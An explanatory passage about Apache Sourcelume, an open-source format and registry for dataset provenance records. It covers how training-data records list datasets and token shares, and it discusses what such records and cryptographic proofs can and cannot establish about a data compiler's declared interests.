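Evidence about training is easier to use if developers publish it in a common format. Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, provides one. The Apache Software Foundation gave it full project status in August 2026 (*The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, 2026).

In November, *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) reported that the Sourcelume project had so far produced a standard format for records about datasets, a registry that stores them, and tools for creating them as part of ordinary software work. Each record covers a dataset's origin, its licence and who has handled it. The project has tested the format on DFM Mímir, a public training collection, by checking each component dataset against the tables in the collection's own report.

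A newer type of record describes a model's training data. It links to each dataset's own record and gives the number of tokens used from that dataset and their share of the total. The developer marks the list of datasets as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Nierbeck and Goodyear compare this type of record to the lists of components that software companies publish for their products, and offer a sample project that shows how to create such a record.

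This could help with a problem in the European disclosure form, which lets a developer cover a small ethics dataset with a general description. In a complete Sourcelume record, the Norm Bank would have its own entry even if it made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. But the project hasn't shown that developers of major commercial models will publish such records, and it relies on them to report their data honestly. Its founders stress that it does not decide whether licensing claims are true. Its dataset records also don't replace a source for each moral claim or a statement of the compilers' commitments.

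Neither a Sourcelume record nor a cryptographic proof can detect a false bias declaration. If Compiler A were paid by a meat producer and declared no interests, the digest would match, the signature would be valid and the proof would pass. The record and proof would still preserve the declaration as it stood when training began. If the payments were later discovered, A couldn't quietly replace the old declaration with a more honest one, and an auditor would know which models had been trained on A's records.
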